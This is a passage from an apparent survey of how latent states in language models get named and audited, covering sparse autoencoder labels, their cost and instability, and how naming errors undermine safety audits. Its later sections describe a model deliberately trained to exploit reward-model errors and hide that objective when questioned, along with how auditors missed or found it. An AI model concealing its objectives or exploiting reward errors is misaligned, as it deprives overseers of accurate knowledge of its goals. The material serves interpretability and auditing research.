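Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, wrote the longer descriptions from Gemma's answers to a twelve-question questionnaire. On average, they worked nearly as well as the new words. The biggest failure was for answers that use "like" often, a habit that is easy to describe in a few English words but that Gemma couldn't report well. So an auditor shouldn't assume that a state has no human name just because the model can't describe it.

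A high score can also go with a poor description. The description for wrong answers specified random words, strings of characters and incomplete sentences. Such answers are certainly wrong, which is all the score measured, but someone reading the description would expect nonsense rather than fluent answers with false content.

Some of the one-word synonyms were very strange. In an informal test, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. As a name for a state, "lack" would predict the model's output reasonably well but mislead nearly every reader.

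Gemma's account of a new word seems to depend partly on where training began, which may explain some of the odd synonyms. Training has to start from an existing embedding. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for answers that use "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

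This method also does not name latent states directly, because a new word takes its meaning from example answers and so stands for a kind of output. To coin a word for a feature, a researcher would first have to collect answers that show what it does, for example by amplifying the feature.

### What a language model can put into words

Asking a model to explain itself can only work for the states that it can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for those states with a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. They calculated how a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, would change the final layer's activations at that token and every later one. They averaged this over positions and a thousand prompts:

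$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation disposes the model to write it, now or later. The average matters because an activation may lead to a word in one sentence without generally standing for it.

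When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens returned "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens returned "secretly" and "trick". Gurnee and colleagues found that only a few of these word-linked directions are strongly active at once, and that most of the model's features lie outside the space they form. When the researchers suppressed that space, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning.

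This is encouraging for auditors, because planning a deception presumably takes complex reasoning. If that reasoning runs through states linked to words, the states that matter most may also be the easiest to name. But the lens can only return tokens from the vocabulary, so a concept the model invented would show up as a mixture of nearby words, or not at all. The basic version also misses concepts that take several tokens to write, and its results are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

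The features outside the space may still have names. Language models represent the part of speech of a word and the length of a line in characters, for example, and people have names for both. So a person can sometimes name a state that the model can't put into words, and "lack" shows that a model can also put into words a state that people can't name.

### Choosing the words first

Instead of finding words for the states, a designer can choose the words and then build a model that has to use them. A *concept bottleneck model* makes predictions in two steps. One part of the network looks at, say, a picture of a bird and estimates concepts that people chose beforehand, such as "yellow breast". The other part predicts the species from those estimates alone. With $c_j$ for the concepts, $y$ for the species and hats for the model's estimates, a common way to train both parts together is to minimise

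$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(\hat y, y) + \lambda \sum_j \ell(\hat c_j, c_j),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of an estimate and $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count. Nobody has to name the variables afterwards, and a user who sees that the model has mistaken a plain breast for a yellow one can correct it.

The names can still be wrong because of *leakage*, where a variable named for one concept also carries information about others. As an illustration, suppose there are four equally common species, which differ in whether the breast is yellow and whether the beak is long. The designer's list contains only "yellow breast". After training, the variable might take these values:

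| Breast | Beak | Value of "yellow breast" |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Long | 0.99 |
| Yellow | Short | 0.90 |
| Plain | Long | 0.10 |
| Plain | Short | 0.01 |

Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, so the name has perfect precision and recall. But the exact value also encodes the beak, so the second part of the network can identify all four species. If the variable held only what its name describes, the network would have to guess between two species and would be right half the time.

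With the usual logarithmic error, the less extreme values add an average of 0.058 to the concept error, while knowing the beak removes $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ from the species error. Leakage therefore lowers the total loss whenever $\lambda$ is below about 12. Above that, the network could still leak by using values closer together, such as 0.999 and 0.99.

An auditor could detect the leak by changing the variable from 0.99 to 0.90. Going by the variable's name, both values mean a yellow breast, but the predicted species changes. More generally, once the true concept is known, its variable should give no further information about anything else. Here it gives one bit of further information, the length of the beak.

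The designer can stop the leak by training the first part of the network separately and rounding its estimates to yes or no. In this example, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. In a real task, the drop depends on how much the list leaves out. The experiments with new words found a related drop when the words were used to control a model rather than to predict something. Replacing a trained word with an ordinary-language description lowered the average from 92% to 83%, and replacing it with the best single word lowered the average to 39%.

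A designer can also let a program choose the words, by fitting a statistical model whose parameters are sentences. Suppose a company wants to predict which customer emails lead to a refund. The model is

$$P(\text{refund} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(x)\Big),$$

where $\phi_k(x)$ is 1 if sentence $k$, such as "mentions a late delivery", is true of email $x$, and 0 otherwise. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. A language model judges whether each sentence is true, and the fitting program searches for sentences and weights that predict refunds well. The state and its name are then the same thing.

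The leak in the bird example can't occur here, because the judge answers only yes or no and doesn't learn from the refunds. If important patterns in the emails don't fit any short sentence, the predictions get worse, and the company can measure the loss by comparing them with an unrestricted model's predictions. A measurable loss is much better than a misleading name, though the judge may still understand a sentence differently from the person who reads it.

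### World models built to be readable

Some researchers hope to do the same for an AI's entire knowledge of the world. *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes a process that would produce a world model in a symbolic language, which people could study much as they study a large program or a physics textbook. It notes that people understand their own world models by breaking complicated things into parts, so that each step is simple enough to hold in mind. According to the proposal, the world itself has this layered structure, and the shortest complete description of a large, varied body of data would reveal it.

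The description must be short in a language that people can read, such as Python. The compression process might do better with an alien language of its own, but it would then have to define that language in Python, and the definition would count towards the total. For data $D$,

$$L_{\text{Python}}(D) \le L_{\text{alien}}(D) + |I|,$$

where the $L$s are the shortest lengths in each language and $|I|$ is the length of an interpreter for the alien language. The proposal expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps from familiar ideas to alien ones. A reader who met an unknown term could follow the chain back to something familiar, and then forward again. A neural network would be a costly definition, because every parameter counts.

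That added length may be too small to matter, however. A network with a billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 gigabytes. If the data take up 800 gigabytes, the network is worth including if it saves more than 0.25% of that. The definition will therefore be readable only if there is a readable one that is even shorter, which is what the proposal set out to show. The proposal acknowledges that its argument depends on the world having the right structure, that very short programs can be cryptic, and that people may reach parts of their own world models only through intuition.

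Most of the work remains to be done. One unsolved problem is recognising the same concept in different data, such as a newspaper's front page, which describes different events every day. Another is automatically sorting raw data into comparable examples, for which the proposal offers only preliminary ideas.

### Will the concepts converge?

Much of this effort would be unnecessary if capable AI systems ended up with human concepts anyway, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) provides the best evidence from chess. Many human chess concepts could be accurately predicted from AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game. Language models should share even more concepts with people, since they learn from human text. Hewitt and colleagues describe an optimistic view on which larger models and more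 data will gradually close any remaining gap.

Some researchers expect the gap between human words and learned states to widen as machines surpass people, although it seemed to narrow while machines were catching up. They reason that people don't yet know how to do what a superhuman system does. They also point to prompts in which changing one meaningless word drastically changes a model's answer, for reasons nobody can yet explain.

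The chess studies don't conflict. McGrath and colleagues looked for human concepts and found many, which shows that AlphaZero shares them but not how much else it has learned. Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts, and those they found often combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. A queen sacrifice and a provoked pawn move are both old ideas, but AlphaZero's choice of when to combine them was new. Such a concept is closer to a state that overlaps the meanings of several words than to one that no person could have conceived.

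So the dispute is largely about how much the new concepts differ from the old ones. If each is close to something people already understand, people can learn and name it, though this takes time and expertise. The grandmasters' progress is modest evidence for that. But the researchers had kept only the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, so a concept too unfamiliar to teach would probably never have reached the grandmasters.

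## Naming millions of states

Each grandmaster needed a set of puzzles and some study to learn one concept from AlphaZero. Nobody can give that much attention to every state of a large language model.

### How many there are

The names that Paulo and colleagues released cover sparse autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and 262,000 features per layer. The total for a whole model is much larger, because each layer has its own dictionary and often several. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, published 256 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, covering each layer and sublayer. A single set with 131,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers contains about 4.2 million features. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained similar sets for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The smallest of these models has only 1.7 billion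 parameters, but a set with 65,000 features at three places in each of its 28 layers contains about 5.5 million features. One of the largest single dictionaries reported, from 2024, has 16 million features and describes activations of GPT-4.

None of these figures is a count of what a model represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes the size of a dictionary, which its designer chooses, from the number of features in the model, which nobody knows. An auditor who named all 16 million entries still wouldn't know how many of the model's states have no entry. A bigger dictionary may not help. When He, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the outputs of attention (the part of a layer that moves information between tokens), their 65,000-feature dictionaries preserved the model's performance less consistently than their 16,000-feature ones. They suspect the larger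 dictionaries split stable features into less consistent pieces.

### What it costs to name them all

If a person needed five minutes to read a state's examples and write a name, naming a million states would take about 83,000 hours, or 42 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Naming the 16 million features of the GPT-4 dictionary would take 667 years.

Language models can name states cheaply. Paulo and colleagues estimate $200 for a million names, which looks low given their own scoring costs. Those imply a price of about 34 cents per million tokens for Llama 70B. Their labeller reads at least 1,280 tokens of examples per feature, so a million names would cost at least $435 at that price, before counting the instructions. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated $160 per million names with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The $200 figure therefore fits a small, cheap labeller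 better than Llama 70B. The choice of labeller changes the cost about twentyfold, far more than the gap between $200 and $435.

Testing the names costs more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues give these prices for scoring 100,000 features, with 100 passages for each:

| Score | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
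| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The embedding score costs about $50. The cheaper form of simulation needs token probabilities, which the providers of the best closed models don't reveal, so a researcher without a local model would have to pay for the more expensive form.

In 2026 estimates, one-shot names cost about the same, but better names cost far more. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (May 2026) compares a single request for a name with an agent that works in four rounds. In each round, the agent writes test inputs, records the feature's activity, has a language model criticise the name, and revises it. On 26 features, the agent used 13 calls and about 17,000 tokens per feature. With GPT-4o mini this cost $0.006 per feature, 34 times as much as the single request, which implies about $176 for a million one-shot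 names. With the most expensive models, the agent's projected cost stayed under $0.13 per feature, or up to about $125,000 per million features.

At these prices, one-shot names for 16 million features would cost about $2,800, and scoring them by both fuzzing and detection with Llama 70B would cost about $200,000. Money therefore no longer limits how many features the developer of a frontier model can name, although it might still limit a small outside auditor.

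Cost still limits how well people can test the names. For a rare feature, testing a name on 100 active and 100 inactive passages gives little information about its precision on ordinary text. The name in the earlier example fits 400 passages in 100,000, so a scorer would have to read about 25,000 ordinary passages to find 100 that fit. At the price of detection with Llama 70B, that would cost about $1.50 per feature, or $1.5 million for a million features. Filtering the passages with embeddings first could reduce the cost, but it would miss any passage whose connection to the name the embeddings don't capture.

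### States that the sample never activates

A labeller who works from examples needs text that activates the state. Paulo and colleagues use 40 activating passages to write each name and 100 more to score it, and many features of the larger dictionary for Gemma 2 9B were active too seldom to supply them. These are their figures for 10 million tokens of text:

| Dictionary | Text | Active at most 200 times | Never active |
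|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 features | General mix, pieces of 256 tokens | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 features | General mix, pieces of 1,024 tokens | Not given | 5% |
| 131,000 features | The Pile (without copyrighted parts), pieces of 256 tokens | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 features | General mix, pieces of 256 tokens | About 10% | Not given |

The 15% in the first row is about 20,000 features per layer for which the labeller has no examples to read. Two thirds of these features activated on pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length the autoencoder was trained on. Nearly all of them activated on the Pile, a large public collection that is closer to the autoencoder's training data. Paulo and colleagues think the larger dictionary learned more features that are specific to its training data than the smaller one did.

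If a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, the probability that a random sample of $n$ tokens doesn't include it is $(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$. A feature active on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of never appearing in a sample of 10 million tokens, and a less than 1% chance of never appearing in a sample five times as large. A larger sample from the same source doesn't help if the source lacks the kind of text that activates the feature, because then $p$ is zero.

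The states an auditor most wants to find are probably rare, although most rare states are probably uninteresting. A state involved in planning sabotage may never be active on web pages, and a state for recognising a secret trigger phrase almost certainly won't be.

An auditor can collect examples from more relevant text, such as attempts to make the model misbehave, but the labels may then be too narrow. If all the examples are threatening messages, the labeller may write "threats" for a feature that is active on any angry message. To avoid this, the auditor would have to include harmless text that resembles the dangerous text, which means knowing in advance what the dangerous text looks like.

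### Checking a sample of the names

With millions of names, a person can check only a sample. Suppose an auditor checks 300 names drawn at random from 10 million and finds no errors. If a share $p$ of the names were wrong, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.00994. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the names are wrong. For a sample of $n$ names with no errors, the bound is roughly $3/n$.

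A 1% bound still allows 100,000 wrong names among 10 million. To lower the bound to 100 wrong names, the auditor would need to check 300,000 names without finding an error, which would take 12.5 years at five minutes each. The bound also assumes a perfect checker. If the checker notices only half of the wrong names, the bound doubles to 2%. A real sample would also probably contain errors. In the protein study by Jedryszek and Crook, 5 of the 16 claims about a feature's surroundings failed.

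The sample provides even less information about a small subset. If 1,000 of the 10 million states matter for safety, 97% of random samples of 300 contain none of them, so the auditor would usually see the same results even if all 1,000 names were wrong.

*Stratified sampling* divides the states into groups and samples each group separately. If the auditor checks 300 of the 1,000 important names and finds no errors, they can again be 95% confident that at most eight are wrong. This result is much more useful for the same effort. An auditor who wants bounds of 1% on three groups, with 95% confidence that all three hold at once, needs to check about 408 names in each group and find no errors.

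Choosing which states go in the important group is difficult because their names may be wrong. Sorting by name would put a state for threats among the harmless ones if a labeller had called it "formal correspondence". It is better to use criteria that don't rely on the name being right: whether the state is active in transcripts of bad behaviour, whether suppressing it changes what the model refuses to do, how rare it is, and how badly its name scored. This can still miss a dangerous state that isn't active in any of those transcripts.

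### Names that expire

A correct name can become wrong within a few months. Byrnes raised this problem about an AI that learns continually, and a milder version applies to current models, because developers keep training them and releasing new versions. Further training changes a model's activations, so names tested on the old version need retesting on the new one.

Names can also expire when the model stays the same and somebody trains a new dictionary for it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. A program then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, so as to make the pairs as similar as possible on average. They measured similarity by the *cosine*, which is 1 for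 two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. (That allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so even shared features can differ noticeably.)

Two training runs shared 42% of their features when the dictionary had 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a very small model, and 30% when it had 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it, so scaling up dictionaries seems unlikely to produce one definitive list of features.

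Some features that appeared in only one run had good names. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its name scored 0.865 on detection. The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. An auditor with only the second run's dictionary would have had no single entry for the first feature, even though both runs used the same model.

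Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a 2024 paper, reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose mention earlier work that found over 90% overlap for GPT-2. Those dictionaries were smaller and used the older sparsity penalty described in the first section. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with that penalty than with the newer *TopK* design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

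The best reply is that the features that disappear between training runs don't matter much. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated the chance that each feature would reappear in another run. The average was about 0.75, but most features were near 0 or 1, so they compared *stable* features, which reappeared at least 95% of the time, with *unstable* ones, which reappeared at most 5% of the time.

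Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Their names were mostly about the surface of the text, and 38.9% mentioned a substring, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Given only the names, GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds with 88% accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable features did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of the next token than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity.

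They also found that the unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differ. Similarly, two different pairs of factors fitted the four school tests equally well. The sparsity penalty is supposed to select one of these alternatives, but within these regions the result apparently still depends partly on the random seed.

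This makes expiry less serious than it seems from the 30% figure, but I would not extend that conclusion to audits without more evidence. GPT-2 is a small model, and overlap falls as dictionaries grow. The damage measurements are also averages over ordinary text, so a feature that matters only when the model is deceiving someone would barely affect them.

After retraining a dictionary, people can match the new features to the old ones, copy the names of close matches and have a language model name the rest. The new names are cheap, as the prices above show. The greater loss is the work people did on particular features, such as hand checks, interventions and conclusions about what a feature does in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues tried to reduce this loss by pooling features from many runs and building a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training,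 it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. Names for such a dictionary should last longer. However, this method of selection disfavors rare features, which are the least likely to reappear.

### Naming on demand

An auditor investigating one strange conversation needs names for only the states active in it, rather than all 16 million, and perhaps for only those that influenced the answer.

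*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) gives a procedure for choosing features before naming any. The features come from a *cross-layer transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but has features that can write directly to several later layers. The cost of naming and testing is proportional to the number of features, so leaving out irrelevant ones saves money.

To choose the features, they compare a prompt with an altered version that removes the reason for the right answer. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right person. They score feature $f$ at token $t$ by

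$$S(f,t) = \sum_s \big(\Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)}\big)^{\top} g_s(t).$$

Here $\Delta a_f(t)$ is the difference in the feature's activity between the two prompts, $W_f^{(s)}$ is the direction the feature adds at place $s$ in the network, and $g_s(t)$ is the rate at which a measure of the right behaviour changes with the activation there. The sum estimates the feature's contribution to the answer. Chen and colleagues keep the features with the largest absolute scores. A refinement also keeps features that look weak alone but matter in combination with others. In the shop task, 50 features per prompt chosen this way reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as 75 chosen by the baseline methods, which they count as a one-third reduction in interpretation work.

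They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name the kept features could restore, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). With 50 features per prompt, the refined method restored 0.30 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.34 for Gemma 2 2B. With 200, it restored 0.43 and 0.55, and the results varied widely between prompts. So an auditor who named 200 features would still lack around half of the explanation for a very simple answer by a small model. Keeping more features would restore more, but Chen and colleagues think people struggle to understand an explanation with 400 or more.

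A labeller that needs no examples would make naming on demand faster. The trained labellers of Li and colleagues need only a feature's direction, and with 0.8% of the training data they matched the method that copies the name of the most similar feature. An auditor could therefore have a small share of the dictionary named carefully and use such a labeller to name other states as they come up. The labeller could also name a feature that never activates on the available text. There would be no activating examples to check that name against, but a model could write passages that fit the name and test whether any of them activates the feature.

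Naming states on demand works much better for an auditor reading a particular case than for one searching for dangerous states. To support a claim that a model has no dangerous states, an auditor has to consider states that haven't been active in any case so far, and naming on demand leaves those unnamed.

Naming groups of features first is one way to search without reading every name. Suppose a program sorts 16 million features into groups of 1,000 with similar directions, and a person spends five minutes naming each group. Naming the groups takes about eight months, while naming every feature at that pace would take 667 years. The auditor then examines individual features only in the groups that look relevant. Group names might also last longer than feature names, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that regions of activation space reappear across runs when single features don't. They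 did not test names for regions, however.

A group's name may describe its ordinary members and leave out the rare ones. If five features in a group of 1,000 about chemistry concern nerve agents, a labeller who reads 40 members at random will see none of the five about four times in five, and will call the group "chemistry". An auditor worried about weapons would probably open that group anyway, but would be much less likely to look for a feature about blackmail in a group called "polite business letters".

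## What wrong names do to an audit

Suppose an auditor skips the group called "polite business letters", finds nothing about blackmail elsewhere, and reports that the model has no states for blackmail. The report relies on an argument with five premises:

1. The states in the dictionary cover everything the model represents that could matter for safety.
2. Their names are right.
3. The names hold on the inputs that matter.
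4. The auditor's search reaches every relevant name.
5. The search found nothing worrying.

If all five are true, the model represents nothing worrying. The auditor can directly observe only the last one, and a wrong name can make any of the others false.

A wrong name can hide a gap in the dictionary's coverage. If a feature named "threats" skipped some threats, as the feature for words starting with S skips "short", an auditor who trusted the name would have no reason to look for the missing ones elsewhere.

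The second premise fails if a labeller calls a state for threats "formal correspondence". The third can fail even when the name is right on every input the labeller saw, as Karne found with Serbian. The fourth fails if the auditor searches for "deceiving the user" but the state's accurate name is "tells people what they want to hear".

The conclusion also applies only to what the model represents. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) say that a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings. They don't require the model to represent the objective internally, so by their definition a model could have a dangerous objective without having a state that anyone could name.

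### Ten million names and a chain of eight

Suppose a dictionary has 10 million states, of which 100 are dangerous. An auditor relying on the states' names flags 90% of the dangerous states and mistakenly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

About one flag in 112 is real. Checking every flag at five minutes each would take 841 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

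The auditor can learn almost nothing from the length of the list. A model with no dangerous states would still produce about 10,000 flags, and chance would move that number up or down by about 100. An increase of 90 real flags is too small to distinguish from that variation.

An auditor who only wants to know whether the model has *any* dangerous states has an easier task, because a random sample of 500 flags would include at least one dangerous state about 99% of the time. This works only if the auditor can recognise a dangerous state on inspection, and only because the model has many of them. If it had just one, there would be a 10% chance that the state wasn't flagged, and otherwise it would be one of 10,000 flags.

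An auditor who explains a single answer by tracing how features contribute to one another, as in the Dallas example, relies on every name in the chain. If there are eight names, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole chain is right with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. For the chain to be right 90% of the time, each name would have to be right 98.7% of the time.

One wrong name needn't invalidate the explanation. If the feature named "Texas" responds to both Texas and Oklahoma, the model's steps from Dallas to Austin still make sense. But an auditor who concludes that no step involved deceiving the user needs all eight names to be right about whether their features involve deception.

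### Errors that labellers share

The 43% figure assumes that errors in the names are independent. Without that assumption, the probability that all eight names are right could range from 20%, if no two errors ever occur in the same chain, to 90%, if the names are always right or wrong together.

Shared errors can help the average chain, but they do much more damage to a search. If each of the 100 dangerous states independently has a 10% chance of being misnamed, the chance that the auditor misses all of them is $0.1^{100}$, which is effectively zero. If all 100 names depend on whether the labeller understands one thing, the auditor finds every dangerous state 90% of the time and none of them 10% of the time. The auditor misses ten states on average in both cases, but only shared errors have a realistic chance of producing an empty list for a dangerous model.

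Shared errors are also harder to detect. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, an October 2026 audit of a dataset, give an unusually clear example. The dataset contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, each with one of 16 labels such as "letter", "memo" or "invoice". Researchers use it to test programs that classify documents. A team of seven undergraduates spent about two years checking every page, and they found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. (This includes pages that fit no category and pages that fit more than one.)

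The errors were systematic. Of the 3,878 pages labeled "letter" that the team could relabel, 84% were memos, and of the 2,129 labeled "invoice", 87% were budgets. The dataset's creators had never published definitions of the categories, so the same confusion appeared in both the training and test pages.

Larson and Leach then tried *confident learning*, a standard way to find wrong labels automatically. It trains a model on some of the labeled pages and flags other pages where the model's predicted probabilities clearly disagree with the label. This works well when errors are rare and haphazard, because a model trained on thousands of correctly labeled letters will give a mislabeled memo a low probability of being a letter. Here, the models had learned from the wrong labels to classify some memos as letters, so their predictions agreed with those labels.

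They ran the method with eleven models on the 40,000 test pages, where the team had found 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful. It caught between 10.5% and 22.8% of them. The most accurate model caught the fewest, and with that model the method estimated that only 2.0% of the labels were wrong. A model that is better at learning the labels is presumably also better at learning their mistakes. (About 35% of the test pages also have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, which would make the mistakes easier to memorise.)

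Placeholder pages are the best example of how wrong labels can lead classifiers to agree on a wrong answer. These pages say only that the image isn't available online. They belong to none of the dataset's 16 categories, but most are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set, including 11 that had a different label. Anyone who took this agreement as confirmation would have been very confident in a wrong answer.

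These percentages are for labels on documents, so they don't carry over to names for latent states. But the method that failed resembles the usual test of a name. If the scorer and the labeller learned what "formal correspondence" means from much the same text, the scorer may accept that name for a feature that responds to politely worded threats. The name would then score well, and nobody would check it again.

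### Four teams look for a hidden objective

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting something for the auditors to find. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective.

The objective involves *reward models*, programs that imitate human ratings and produce the scores used to train a chatbot. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate, or penalising answers that tell people to see a doctor. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models score highly. They also trained it to hide this tendency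 when questioned.

Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data. These included 4.5 million sequences of ordinary text, with the invented documents mixed in at a rate of one in 10,000, so about 450 in all. The fourth team could only send the model messages. Once a team found the invented documents, the rest was easy, so Marks and colleagues recorded how long that took:

| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Researcher-hours |
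|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | A feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Odd behaviours, then a feature for reward-model errors | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | Prompts that made the model mention reward models, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Did not find them | More than 70 |

Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model a sentence stating that the assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviours, and listed the features most active on the final full stop. The feature for reward-model errors came after almost 200 others in the list. It would have appeared much earlier in a list for the word "behaviors".

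Team 2 noticed that the model kept adding things like film recommendations to unrelated answers. The team found a feature that was active at these abrupt changes of subject, then looked through features with similar directions. The team later wrote a prompt listing the strange behaviours it had collected, and the eighth most active feature on that prompt was the one for reward-model errors.

In both cases, the training passages on which the feature was most active led the teams to the invented documents. A short name would have been enough to send them to those passages, and a mediocre one might have been. But someone skimming 200 names for signs of trouble could easily have passed over the same feature if it had been named "news about AI research".

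The result also depended heavily on the invented documents being in the data. Marks and colleagues later used Team 1's sentence as the query in a *semantic search*, where a small, unrelated model ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query's. One of the invented documents ranked twentieth. The search doesn't use the audited model, so Team 1's quick success is weak evidence that the feature exposed something hidden in the model.

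Features did better than semantic search on other inputs. Given a transcript in which the model put chocolate in a recipe, semantic search usually failed to find the documents, but the reward-model features were active. Marks and colleagues also listed the features that were active at the marker opening the assistant's turn on more than 90% of ordinary questions. Two of the 83 features were about reward-model errors. But they ran these comparisons after the game, when they knew what they were looking for, and a blind auditor might not have thought to run them.

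Comparing four teams of different sizes and backgrounds can't establish which tools work best. Team 3 first reached the documents by accident, when it searched for an invented person's name that the document-writing model overused, although the team was about to search for "reward model" anyway.

### Automated auditors

An automated auditor can play the same game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a July 2025 post, describes AI agents that investigate models on their own and reports that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning this game. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the audited model and failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents.

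The autoencoder seems to have needed explicit text about reward-model errors before it formed a clear feature for them. This is a serious limitation because, in a real audit, the dangerous text may be extremely rare, or the behaviour may have built up from many documents, none of which mentions it.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in free text and sometimes confabulate. They trained these and their sparse autoencoders only on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditing agent because it hadn't learned about the original game. The agent won if its report established that the model had learned about reward-model errors as a documented phenomenon.

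| Training data the agent could search | With natural language autoencoders | With sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won 12% to 15% of the time, against under 3% without them | No reliable gain |
| Ordinary text with the invented documents mixed in | No gain; search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| That text plus the data from later training | Won more often than without them | No reliable gain |

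The percentages come from Anthropic's summary of the work. In a typical successful audit without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, received one containing chocolate, and read descriptions of the activations across the answer. Some descriptions attributed the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The sparse autoencoder returned features for particular habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. The agent couldn't find the objective even with accurate names for those features, because the dictionary didn't cover it.

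The agents also did worse when they had more data to search. Agents with only the ordinary text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents that also had the data from later training had access to the same documents, but they mostly searched the later data, apparently because they expected bad behaviour to come from it.

A win rate of 12% to 15% is probably better than an outside auditor would get from the same tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder at the layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model errors. The output of autoencoders trained at a later layer often mentioned specific habits but never the reward model, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The grading may also have raised the win rate a little. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, and the researchers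 had revised its instructions to credit evidence from inside the model after finding that it undervalued such evidence under an earlier version.

Results outside this game are mixed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected surprising behaviours of language models and tested explanations of them by editing the prompts. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcript. Such a tool may therefore give an auditor a plausible explanation without helping them predict anything new.

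### Search terms and certificates

The teams that won the game used features to find documents, which they then read. A name used this way is a *search term* that the auditor uses to decide where to look. The auditor can then check what is there, so a wrong name only wastes some time.

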